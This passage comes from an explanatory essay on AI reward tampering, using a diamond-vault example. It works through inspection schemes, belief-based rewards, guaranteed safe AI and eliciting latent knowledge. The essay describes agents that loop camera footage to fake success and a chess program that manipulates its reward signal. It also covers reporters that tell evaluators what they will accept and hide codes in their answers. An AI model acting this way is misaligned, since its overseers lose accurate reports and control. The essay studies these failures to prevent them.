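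Secrets can also still help detect tampering if the agent doesn't know them. Suppose a trusted device adds the watermark after the agent issues its command, and the tests run on a computer the agent can't access. The agent is then in much the same position as Satchidanandan and Kumar's malicious sensor, which also sees the true state but can't separate the watermark from the disturbance. Their argument should apply here too, with the same restriction to stable systems with a known model.

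A hidden camera is harder to keep secret than a watermark. Once the owner penalises the agent for something that only the hidden camera could have recorded, the agent has evidence that the camera exists, and further training would favour behaviour that avoids the camera. The watermark consists of new random numbers in every run, so learning the old numbers doesn't help the agent predict the new ones.

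Later inspection relies least on a model of the attack. If the owner opens the vault in the morning, it doesn't matter how the agent faked the footage. The owner doesn't need to do this every day. In the original vault, suppose the owner inspects a random share p of runs and rewards the agent in those runs according to what is actually there. Looping then earns 1 − 0.7p on average and guarding earns 0.8, so guarding earns more once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If the owner also deducts 10 whenever an inspection finds the vault empty but the footage showed a diamond, looping earns 1 − 7.7p, and inspecting 3% of runs is enough.

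These figures assume that the agent can't predict or influence the inspection, and that the inspection can still reveal what happened. The inspector would have to test the stone, not just look at it. Finding an empty pedestal can change what the agent does on later nights, but it doesn't recover the diamond.

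## Can the requirement be stated over the hidden state of the world?

The requirement can be stated over the hidden state. Once the designer decides that "diamond" refers to the stone in the vault, the formula "always diamond" accepts exactly the runs the owner wants. The agent then has the harder job of finding a plan that is likely to satisfy the formula without seeing the state. The owner may also want to check after a run whether the plan worked, which is also harder than stating the requirement. A correct model of the vault is enough for planning but not for checking, because a theft can leave the same record as a success.

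### Planning without seeing the state

The usual method combines the world with the automaton for the formula. In the version that Ramasubramanian and colleagues use, each state of the combined system is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton. When the world moves to s′, the automaton reads the propositions that are true there and moves to

q′ = δ(q, L(s′)),

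where L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition rule. A question about a whole run then becomes a question about which pairs the system reaches.

Because L depends on the hidden state, q is hidden too, so the agent may not know how much of its task it has completed. For "always diamond", q records whether the diamond has ever been missing. If the agent loops the camera, q is "never missing" with probability 0.3 and "missing at least once" with probability 0.7, and the agent cannot tell which from later footage. The planner can still compare the 0.3 probability of "never missing" with the 0.8 probability it would have if the agent guarded the diamond.

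In longer tasks, the agent can also stop and look. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints*, first solve the easier problem in which the agent sees everything. This gives a recommended action for every pair from which success is assured. The real agent keeps a set B of pairs that are still possible, and compares two sets of actions:

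- Progress(B) contains every action recommended for at least one pair in B.
- Allow(B) contains the actions that keep success assured whichever pair in B is the real one.

If every action in Progress(B) is also in Allow(B), the agent picks a recommended action at random. Otherwise it uses its sensors to shrink B. Suppose a thief is waiting at either the north or the south door, and the agent has only one bar. Barring the north door is recommended in one case and barring the south door in the other, but neither action is safe in both, so the agent first has to find out where the thief is. Fu and Topcu prove that, with a good enough set of sensors, the agent satisfies the formula with probability 1.

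They assume that each sensing action reveals whether some statement is true, without changing the answer. Opening the vault reveals whether the diamond is there. If someone can loop the footage, looking through the camera reveals only whether the camera shows a diamond.

### Thresholds on belief

A designer can also write the agent's uncertainty into the formula, for example "at every step, the probability that the diamond is there is at least 0.95". This probability depends only on the history, so a program with the right model can check the requirement. In the original vault, the program accepts the run in which the agent guards and the diamond appears, because the probability is 1, and rejects looping, because the probability is 0.3.

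When the thief can loop the camera too, the belief that the diamond is still there is only 8/9 after a successful night of guarding, so no run meets the requirement. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would accept those runs, but the diamond would be gone in one out of nine of them. The threshold only sets how much error the owner will accept.

A threshold on the belief at every step can also leave a low probability that the condition holds for the whole run. Suppose a guard dog is at its post with probability 0.95 at each of ten steps, independently. The belief never falls below 0.95, but the chance that the dog is there throughout is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The vault avoids this problem because a stolen diamond stays stolen, so a diamond that is there at the last step was there throughout. An owner who cares about the whole run should put the threshold on the probability of the whole formula.

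### How hard is the planning problem?

The computation needed to plan over beliefs grows quickly with the number of states. A world with 20 states has more than a million possible sets of states, and if the agent tracks probabilities, the number of possible beliefs is infinite.

Fu and Topcu cite two worst-case results. Finding a controller for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is limited, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The second result covers games with no time limit, in which an agent with finite memory plays against an opponent and must satisfy a temporal logic formula. Just deciding whether the agent can be certain of success is EXPTIME-complete, so the computing time must grow exponentially in the worst case.

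Exact probabilities are harder still. In 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. "Eventually goal" is one of the simplest temporal formulas, so no general algorithm can exist for the richer ones either.

Planners therefore accept less than the best plan. Ramasubramanian and colleagues limit the controller's memory, which keeps the problem finite but may exclude a better plan that uses more of the history. None of this matters in the simplified vault, because the agent makes only one decision that has any effect.

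### Rewards computed from beliefs

A learning agent needs a reward as well as a formula, and the reward can't depend directly on a state that nobody sees. Bill Hibbard's proposal, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to compute it from the agent's model of the world. From its history h, the agent first picks the most probable model,

λ(h) = argmax P(h | m) ρ(m) over models m,

where the prior ρ(m) = 2^(−length of m) favours short programs. It then averages utility over the hidden histories z that the chosen model allows:

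u(h) = Σ P(z | h, m) u(h, z).

If the utility is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the probability the agent assigns to the diamond being there. In the original vault, this gives each history the same value as the type-cast utility did. Guarding is again worth 0.8 and looping 0.3, so the agent guards.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples rather than a general proof. In both, the agent can overwrite its own readings, but it earns utility for matching a variable in the world. In the second, the variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that observes the variable is right on three of every four steps and half the time on the remaining one, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its readings.

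Those agents leave their readings alone because they are paid for accurate guesses. The vault agent is paid for the diamond, and it refuses to loop only because looping protects the diamond less well. If looping protected it equally well, both actions would earn 0.8 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show this in general. They split the state into the condition of the agent's sensors and an inner state š, which is everything else. If utility depends only on š, the value of an action a is

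V(a) = Σ B(š | a) u(š),

where B(š | a) is the probability of š after a. The condition of the sensors has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by tampering and loses nothing either. It still has a reason to keep the camera honest if it will need the footage for a later decision. Hibbard points out that even this reason disappears if the world is deterministic and the agent has already learned how it works.

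Everitt and Hutter also show that a requirement over states can still reward tampering, because "the camera shows a diamond" is also a fact about the state. To prevent this, the requirement has to refer to the diamond and leave out what the sensors report.

### When the model is wrong

The calculation in favour of guarding used the correct model. Suppose instead that the agent's model has no variable for the camera's condition and treats every image as a true view of the vault. The agent has always seen a diamond after "loop", so its model implies that "loop" always keeps the diamond safe.

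| History | How often it follows the action | Belief under the correct model | Belief under the model without looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard, then a diamond on the screen | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| guard, then an empty pedestal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| loop, then a diamond on the screen | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With the wrong model, the agent still expects a reward of 0.8 for guarding but expects 1 for looping. It therefore loops, and the diamond survives three times in ten. The agent is trying to protect the diamond, as the designer intended, and it loops because it is mistaken about how to do that, not because it is trying to deceive anyone.

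As with the undocumented relay, more footage would fit both models, so someone would have to open the vault to find the mistake. Hibbard's rule for choosing a model would even favour the wrong one, which is probably shorter because it has no variable for the camera's condition. If the correct model takes ten more bits to write down, the rule favours the wrong one by 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, however many runs the agent watches.

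In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard accepts that errors in the model become errors in the utility function, and adds that they can also cause serious failures that are less subtle than tampering. This is true of many errors. For example, an agent with a bad model of doors will soon collide with one. But an error about the camera can last because it makes the agent's results look better.

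An agent could keep several models instead of choosing one. If it averages over the two models in the table, it loops whenever it gives the wrong model a probability above 5/7 (about 71%). *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that instead judges each action by its worst value under any model in a plausible set. Looping is worth 1 under one model and 0.3 under the other, so its worst value is 0.3. Guarding is worth 0.8 under both, so the agent guards.

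This works only if the set includes the correct model. With odds of 1,024 to 1 against that model, the set would have to cover more than 99.9% of the agent's probability. In a realistic problem, a set that wide would also contain many far-fetched models in which guarding ends badly.

### What a belief-based reward requires

Everitt and colleagues propose belief-based rewards as a remedy for tampering with the reward function's input. For this to work, they say, the reward function must interpret the agent's belief correctly, and the belief must contain the relevant fact. Interpreting the belief is difficult if it is a list of numbers inside a neural network. And an agent that learns only to predict its observations has no reason to keep track of the diamond unless some future observation may depend on it.

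Their example of the agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens meets these conditions. The agent can add up to four pictures, but a fifth attempt clears the lens. To predict what it will see then, it has to remember where the real diamonds are. In the vault, a permanent loop removes this reason to keep track of the diamonds. The owner could restore the reason by opening the vault each morning and training the agent to predict what they will find. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the reward function can also encourage such evidence, by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has done the task.

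A reward over full histories could do everything a belief-based reward can, because the belief is computed from the history. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward exists that avoids tampering. It rewards the agent only while the agent follows that policy. They admit that this is rarely useful, since a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A belief has the advantage of summarising a long history in the form the agent already uses for planning.

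### Can the agent tamper with its own beliefs?

If the reward depends on the belief, the agent might try to change the belief instead of the camera. It can't do this by planning to mislead itself. Under the agent's own model, the average of its future beliefs after an action equals the probability it gives the fact now:

Σ P(o | a) b(diamond | a, o) = P(diamond | a).

Here o is the next observation and b is the belief that follows it. False footage doesn't help an agent that knows the footage will be false, so looping earned only 0.3.

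The agent could instead overwrite the number in its memory. If it plans with its current model, it gains nothing by doing this, because the model gives the diamond the same chance of survival whatever the memory later contains. Hibbard proves a related result, that an agent which rewrites itself only when the change scores better under its current utility function won't replace that function. He assumes that nothing else in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. An agent that learns by trial and error has less protection. If its reward is whatever number is in memory, and it once happens to write a 1 there, training makes it more likely to do so again.

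Legitimate updates to the model cause a different problem. Suppose the reward equals the first number in the agent's belief, the probability that the diamond is in the vault. An update then reverses the order, so that the first number becomes the probability that the diamond is gone. The updated agent would get more reward by letting the thief in, although nothing in the vault has changed.

Everitt and colleagues compare two ways an agent might treat such an update. An agent that expects its future self to act on the new model may have an incentive to block the update, or to have the reward function changed to match. An agent that plans as if it will always use its current model has no incentive to influence the update, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

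An agent may also have to learn the requirement itself, which gives it one more belief to manipulate. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper describes a chess program that is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 to its owner and one-third sure that it is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both hypotheses. The program can lose on purpose and set its own reward signal to 1. Only the second hypothesis fits that signal, so the program becomes certain that its owner wanted it to lose and counts the result as a perfect score.

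Their remedy allows the program only actions after which it expects the same rewards as an honest signal would give, based on its current uncertainty about the owner. Such actions can't shift its view of the owner's wishes in a predictable direction. The program then values losing at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it avoids losing. To apply the restriction, the designer needs some states known to be free of tampering. In a toy experiment with ten possible utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states were enough.

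### What does "diamond" refer to in a learned model?

In the simplified vault, the model has a variable named "diamond" because a person put it there. A model that an agent learns from data has no such names, so something has to connect the word "diamond" in the requirement to a part of the model.

*Model-based Utility Functions* states the requirement using a description, which an algorithm matches to part of the agent's learned model. In Hibbard's first example, the world has three variables and the agent observes two of them. The requirement refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one variable. For a real agent, the description might include text, images and recordings, for instance of a person whose health the agent should protect. Hibbard notes that a description might match nothing in the model, or several things. He does not specify the matching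 algorithm, and he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

For the vault, the owner might supply a hundred photographs of the diamond as examples. A learned model could contain one variable for the diamond and another for its image on the screen. If the owner took all the photographs with an untampered camera, the two variables would agree in every example, so the photographs would fit either one. If the requirement were matched to the image variable, it would again be a requirement about observations.

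Even a good match can fail later, when the agent learns a better model, because the agent's goal refers to the states of its old model and may have no clear meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). One approach he explored is to look for a translation between the two models under which their states behave as similarly as possible.

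Such a translation can go wrong in the vault example. Suppose the old model has two states, "present" and "gone", and treats the camera as always accurate. The new model has four states, because the diamond can be present or gone and the camera can be working or looped. After the first night, each old state only keeps producing the same image. Three of the new states produce a diamond on the screen, so a translation based on behaviour matches all three with "present". The agent's new model includes tampering, but its translated goal still counts the state with a missing diamond and a looped camera as success.

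John Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* argues that people care about variables in their own models of the world, which may not correspond to anything in the AI's model, or even in the world. For example, the owner might care about keeping "my grandmother's diamond". A model could predict every atom in the vault without a variable for whose diamond it was, and two identical stones would differ only in their past. Making the model more accurate doesn't solve this problem, because the owner's concept still has to be connected to the model.

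### Checking a plan against an explicit model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to write the model down and prove things about it. "Guaranteed safe AI" is their name for a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
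- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

A verifier needs a world model to check outcomes, such as "the diamond stays in the vault". Without one, it can check only rules about how outputs depend on inputs, such as "never send the loop command". A world model also lets the specification refer to facts that nobody observes, or to what a group of wise people would say about an outcome if asked.

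The position paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models formally derived from the laws of physics are at level 4. It ranks specifications on a similar scale, from none to a complete account of everything people might want. A logical formula that uses neural networks to link human concepts to physical states is in the middle of that scale. Those networks serve as a labelling function, so they can be wrong in the same ways as one.

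At level 5 for world models, designers use no model and prove that the specification holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers might treat sensors this way while using weaker models elsewhere. In the vault, the verifier would accept only plans that protect the diamond whatever the camera shows. Guarding would still get 0.8, since it doesn't depend on the camera. But the verifier would need another source for its model of how commands affect the diamond, because learning that model from the footage would mean trusting the camera again. Designers also couldn't use the footage to confirm afterwards that the plan had worked.

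### How strong would the guarantees be?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will also meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

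As with the 99% accurate detector, the value of ε has to hold for the plan the AI chooses, not only for ordinary behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. If the owner asks only for a survival probability of 0.8, guarding satisfies the specification. But under the model without looping, "loop" satisfies it too, and nothing in the specification makes the agent prefer guarding.

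People are especially hard to model. The proposal is to list a range of possible behaviours for each person and prove that the plan is safe for all of them. Suppose guarding succeeds 95% of the time against a clumsy thief, 80% against a skilled one, and never against an insider with a key. If the model includes all three, the guaranteed success rate is 0%, which is true but useless. Leaving out the insider raises it to 80%, but the guarantee is then false on any night when the insider comes. Most of the dispute about guaranteed safe AI is over whether a model can be broad enough to be safe and still narrow enough to prove something useful.

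### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no adequate formal model exists for most of the real world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone, so those facts would have to come from data, with suitable allowance for uncertainty.

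Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Some supporters reply that the critics are attacking a stronger claim than the programme makes. Dickson describes supporters as expecting proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can contain probabilities of harm, so the aim is a known level of risk. Another supporter, commenting on Dickson's post, agrees with most of the specific criticisms but expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. That would help the verifier more than the world model, which needs measurements as well as proofs.

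*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by a supporter, drew further objections in its comments. One commenter asked how anyone could write a model of human psychology broad enough to cover every way an AI might exploit it. Another comment dismissed the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible, and said that monitoring the system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

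The point about monitoring is weaker than the one about psychology. Checking whether the model still fits is worthwhile, because a guarantee depends on its model. But if the model leaves out the possibility of looped camera footage, a monitor that relies on the camera will detect no mismatch, since the looped footage shows the diamond just as the model predicts.

The approach has the best record where people control the environment. Engineers already build explicit models for aircraft controllers, and prove that robots avoid collisions or that a control system stays within a safe region. One of the more sympathetic commenters on the 2025 debate saw software security as the most promising use, and in software the verifier can have access to the whole state. Less than a year after the position paper, a supporter conceded that the wider programme had no compelling demonstrations yet. By then,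 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was funding projects that could test it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, so is a sufficiently accurate world model.

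That second argument shows at most that an accurate model could exist inside the AI. The verifier needs a model that people can read, with a part they can identify as representing the diamond. An AI whose predictor represents the camera's wiring may have all the information the owner lacks, but in a form the owner can't use.

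## Can an AI be trained to report what the sensors do not show?

No known training method guarantees that an AI will report what the sensors do not show, but nobody has shown that training must fail. An AI that can predict what happens when someone loops the vault's camera footage may already have the information the owner lacks. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report that information honestly when asked. A latent variable here is a fact the person asking cannot observe directly, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

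Christiano and colleagues prefer this approach to endlessly adding sensors. They think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it.

### A predictor and a reporter

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the SmartVault's predictor works in two steps. For each plan, it first predicts what will happen in the vault, then what the camera will show. They suggest attaching a second output, the reporter, to the result of the first step.

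Before running each plan, the owner could then ask the reporter whether the diamond would still be on the pedestal afterward. If the answer was no, the owner could reject the plan without knowing how the diamond would disappear.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts the problem to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. The reporter needs to distinguish footage of an untouched diamond from footage that looks the same for some other reason, but it doesn't need to explain an unfamiliar technology.

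"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of what a predictor "knows", but some cases are clear. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will tear a week later and reveal an empty pedestal. It could hardly do so without representing the theft. If the reporter still answers that the diamond is there, it has failed. But if the predictor never determines whether the diamond is gone, the reporter has no knowledge of the theft to report.

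### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest training method starts with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including some crude attempts at tampering. People answer questions about these runs, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Researchers hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that people can't follow.

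Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

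In the vault example, they might answer "Is the diamond there?" as follows. The last row uses the undocumented command from earlier, which here loops the camera and lets the thief in.

| Case | In the training data? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard, then a diamond on the screen | yes | yes | yes |
| guard, then an empty pedestal | yes | no | no |
| a thief tapes a photograph to the lens in full view and leaves with the diamond | yes | no | no |
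| relay 7, then a diamond on the screen | no | yes | no |

In every training case, the person's conclusion is correct. The human simulator gives that conclusion, and so does the direct translator, because the predictor also represents these easy cases correctly. Training changes a reporter in response to its errors, and neither reporter makes any, so the scores give no reason to prefer one to the other.

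Human labelling mistakes would break the tie in favour of the human simulator, because it copies them and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of one label in a billion may be achievable with realistic care, though taking that much care over every label could be too expensive. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, using an AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. They treat labelling mistakes as a more manageable problem than the tie itself, which remains even when every label is right.

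### Can better labels separate them?

One way to distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that imitates a human observer is to find cases where the person labelling the run knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the run. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

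But another bad reporter could check all hundred flaws. It would draw the best possible conclusions from human concepts and match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that depended on physics people don't understand, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory.

People could use AI assistants to learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and effective, but think that this could still take too much computing power. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less than training one that can also explain why. If explanations take much more computing power than predictions, the vault's AI will use facts that its owners don't have the computing power to learn. A reporter that simulates people who have learned as much as they can with the available computing power would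 then pass every test but leave out those facts.

A more ambitious proposal is for people to adopt the predictor's own model of the world and use it to label the runs. But that model may have no variable for a diamond, which is the ontology problem discussed in the previous section.

### Extra sensors and experiments

The owner could also install hidden sensors, whose readings the AI never has to predict, and show those readings to the people who label the runs. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that the human simulator can adapt by predicting the readings of every sensor, including the hidden ones, and working out what a person would conclude from all of them. The AI might notice the hidden sensors or infer their positions from the owner's past behaviour, and it can guess when it isn't sure.

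A variation is to train a model that predicts any sensor's reading from its description. The owner could then ask about thousands of sensors without building them. But every training example comes from a sensor that somebody installed. Given the description of one that doesn't exist, the model might treat this as evidence that somebody had altered the data, and predict readings on that basis. Even an accurate model wouldn't help if the AI finds and corrupts every sensor in the building, because the correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor there would be the corrupted reading.

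In another proposal, a second AI designs an experiment that would reveal any tampering, such as building an X-ray machine to inspect the pedestal. But the experiment could itself tamper with the vault, and the result would then look like evidence of earlier tampering. The owner might try to distinguish the two cases by the experiment's length, assuming that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering.

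The Alignment Research Center describes a case where this test fails. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo and reveal. Tampering that took 200 steps can then be revealed in 10. Tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to reveal, which is more than the 210 needed to tamper with a clean vault for 200 steps and then reveal it. By this test, the most thoroughly tampered vault would look cleaner than an untouched one.

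The owner could instead look for plans that resemble obvious tampering. An AI that loops the camera has to choose which image to show, and a small change to its plan might make that image show two diamonds on the pedestal. People could then reject the original plan because it is similar to one that is plainly wrong.

This fails if small changes stop the tampering. In the Center's extreme example, the AI first installs a device that checks a fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and cuts the power to its motors if any action differs from the plan. Every nearby plan then leaves the AI motionless and the camera untampered with. A realistic case doesn't need such a device, because in a chaotic environment a small early change can make later actions impossible.

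### Penalties on how the reporter works

If the two reporters can't be told apart by their answers, it might be possible to tell them apart by their inner workings. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty based on those workings to the training score, so that training favors the reporter with the lower penalty when both score equally on their answers.

| What the owner penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
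|---|---|---|
| complexity | the simulator has to contain a model of a person | translating from a very large predictor could be more complex than modelling a person |
| computing time | the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | simulating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| use of results that the predictor computes late | the simulator needs the finished footage | it may be clear early on that people will be fooled |
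| working with many different predictors | the simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | it can recognise the intended predictor and answer nonsense with any other |
| inconsistency between cases | the simulator judges each case separately | it can work out which answers will look consistent |

Whether these proposals work can depend on the size of the predictor, as the complexity penalty shows. Suppose the simulator needs a 10-million-bit model of the owner, while the translator needs only 1 million bits for a small predictor. The penalty then favours the translator. If the predictor becomes a hundred times larger and the translator grows in proportion, the translator needs 100 million bits and the penalty favours the simulator. The method could pass every test on small systems and still fail on a large one.

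The penalty for using late results fails in a less obvious way. A thief might loop the camera first and then steal the diamond only if he is sure of not being caught. When the loop starts, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will steal it. But it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter can save time by answering "safe" without using the rest of the prediction. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the reporter may learn it.

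Consistency checks would compare the reporter's answers about similar nights. Suppose the thief puts up a fake screen on two nights, and it tears on only one of them. A human simulator reports a theft when the tear is visible and a safe diamond when it isn't, which would look odd side by side. A more sophisticated reporter could anticipate this comparison, but anticipating every possible comparison might take more work than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument against these checks is far from conclusive. They also leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

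### What the prize produced

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The prizes went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples the Center had listed so far, so none of the 32 was a confirmed solution. The Center found counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions, although some of these counterexamples required more pessimistic assumptions than before.

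One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. If two nights have identical footage but the diamond is safe on only one of them, a direct translator gives different answers about the two nights, while a human simulator gives the same answer. But a bad reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness to choose among stories that people would find plausible.

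Other entrants rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

A third idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second on his first attempt and halves the time on each further attempt. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about 0.002 seconds, between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth, although almost nothing in the world has changed between the ninth and the tenth. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the text but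 greatly changes the situation it describes.

The Center was surprised by how many entrants arrived at ideas it had already considered. This suggests that people find the same approaches natural, but it is little evidence of whether they would work on a real system. A counterexample only has to be possible, because the Center wants a method that works however the predictor turns out to reason. A proposal with a counterexample might still work on every AI that anyone builds. In the 2021 report, Paul Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

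### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. They use causal influence diagrams, the kind of diagram that showed the two paths from the agent's action to its reward. For the vault, the variables are the command A, the diamond's condition Y, the footage M, the reporter's answer D, the evaluator's verdict E and the reward U:

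- A → Y and A → M, because the command affects both the diamond and the footage.
- Y → M, because an honest camera shows what is in the vault.
- A → D and M → D, because the reporter sees the log and the footage.
- M → E, because in this example the evaluator sees only the footage.
- D → U and E → U, because the reward is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

No arrow runs directly from Y to E or U. The evaluator can't see the diamond, so the reward can depend on it only through the footage.

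An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes) for every other value y′,

where Pr comes from the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can therefore be false. After looping the camera in the original vault, a well-informed reporter gives the diamond a 0.3 chance of having survived. "Gone" is the honest answer, and it is untrue three times in ten.

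An agent with a poor model of the world can also give an honest answer that isn't truthful. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a football referee wrongly believes that perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes, ignores them, and makes an honest but false call. The researchers prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to settle the question.

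This definition suits AI systems that make plain statements, but an answer that meets it can leave out a risk the owner cares about. When the thief can also loop the camera, the honest answer after an apparently successful night is "yes", even though the diamond is missing on one in nine such nights. The owner would have to ask for a probability to learn about that risk.

### When training contains learnable mistakes

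Suppose the owner trains a reporter on nights in the original vault. The AI guards on 90% of them and loops on 10%, and the evaluator judges by the screen. This rule is reasonable for someone with only the footage, because a diamond on the screen is real with probability 0.75/0.82, or about 91%. But the reporter also has the command log, so it can identify the nights when the evaluator is probably wrong.

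| Reporter | Answers that match the evaluator | Answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| repeats what the screen shows | 100% | 93% |
| gives its own best guess | 90% | 97% |

The honest reporter is right more often but receives less reward. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a reporter that gives the answer its evaluator would judge true. The term is broader than "human simulator", since the evaluator could also be another AI or an automatic test.

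The evaluator's mistakes are "learnable" if, in some training situation, the verdict the agent should expect differs from the answer it should consider most likely. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training situation. The first theorem on this point is that if training contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The reward is highest when the answer matches the expected verdict, so an agent that maximises the reward gives that verdict even where its own best guess differs.

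Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator presses the wrong button at random on 5% of guarding nights, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still the truth. An honest answer on guarding nights earns 0.95 on average, and no other answer earns more.

### When the evaluator is right throughout training

The owner could remove the looping nights from the training data. On the guarding nights that remain, the screen is always right, so both reporters score 100%. They differ only after training, when somebody loops the camera. The honest reporter, if it has a correct model of the vault, then answers "gone" and is right 70% of the time. The evaluation simulator answers "present" and is right 30% of the time.

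The second theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is also indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards matching the evaluator. The same answers are best for both goals in every training situation, so an agent that always seeks the evaluator's approval gets a perfect training score. But in at least one situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong and the agent still gives the evaluator's answer. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

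If an inspector opened the vault each morning, the training data would include correctly labelled nights when the camera footage was looped. A reporter that only repeated what the screen showed would then be penalized. But the theorem would still apply, with the inspector as the evaluator. The reporter might learn to say what an inspector would find, and be wrong only when something fools the inspector too, such as a glass replica.

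That would be a real improvement. An evaluation simulator does harm only where its evaluator is wrong, so an owner who can't be sure of getting an honest reporter can still benefit from a better evaluator.

### How much do the theorems rule out?

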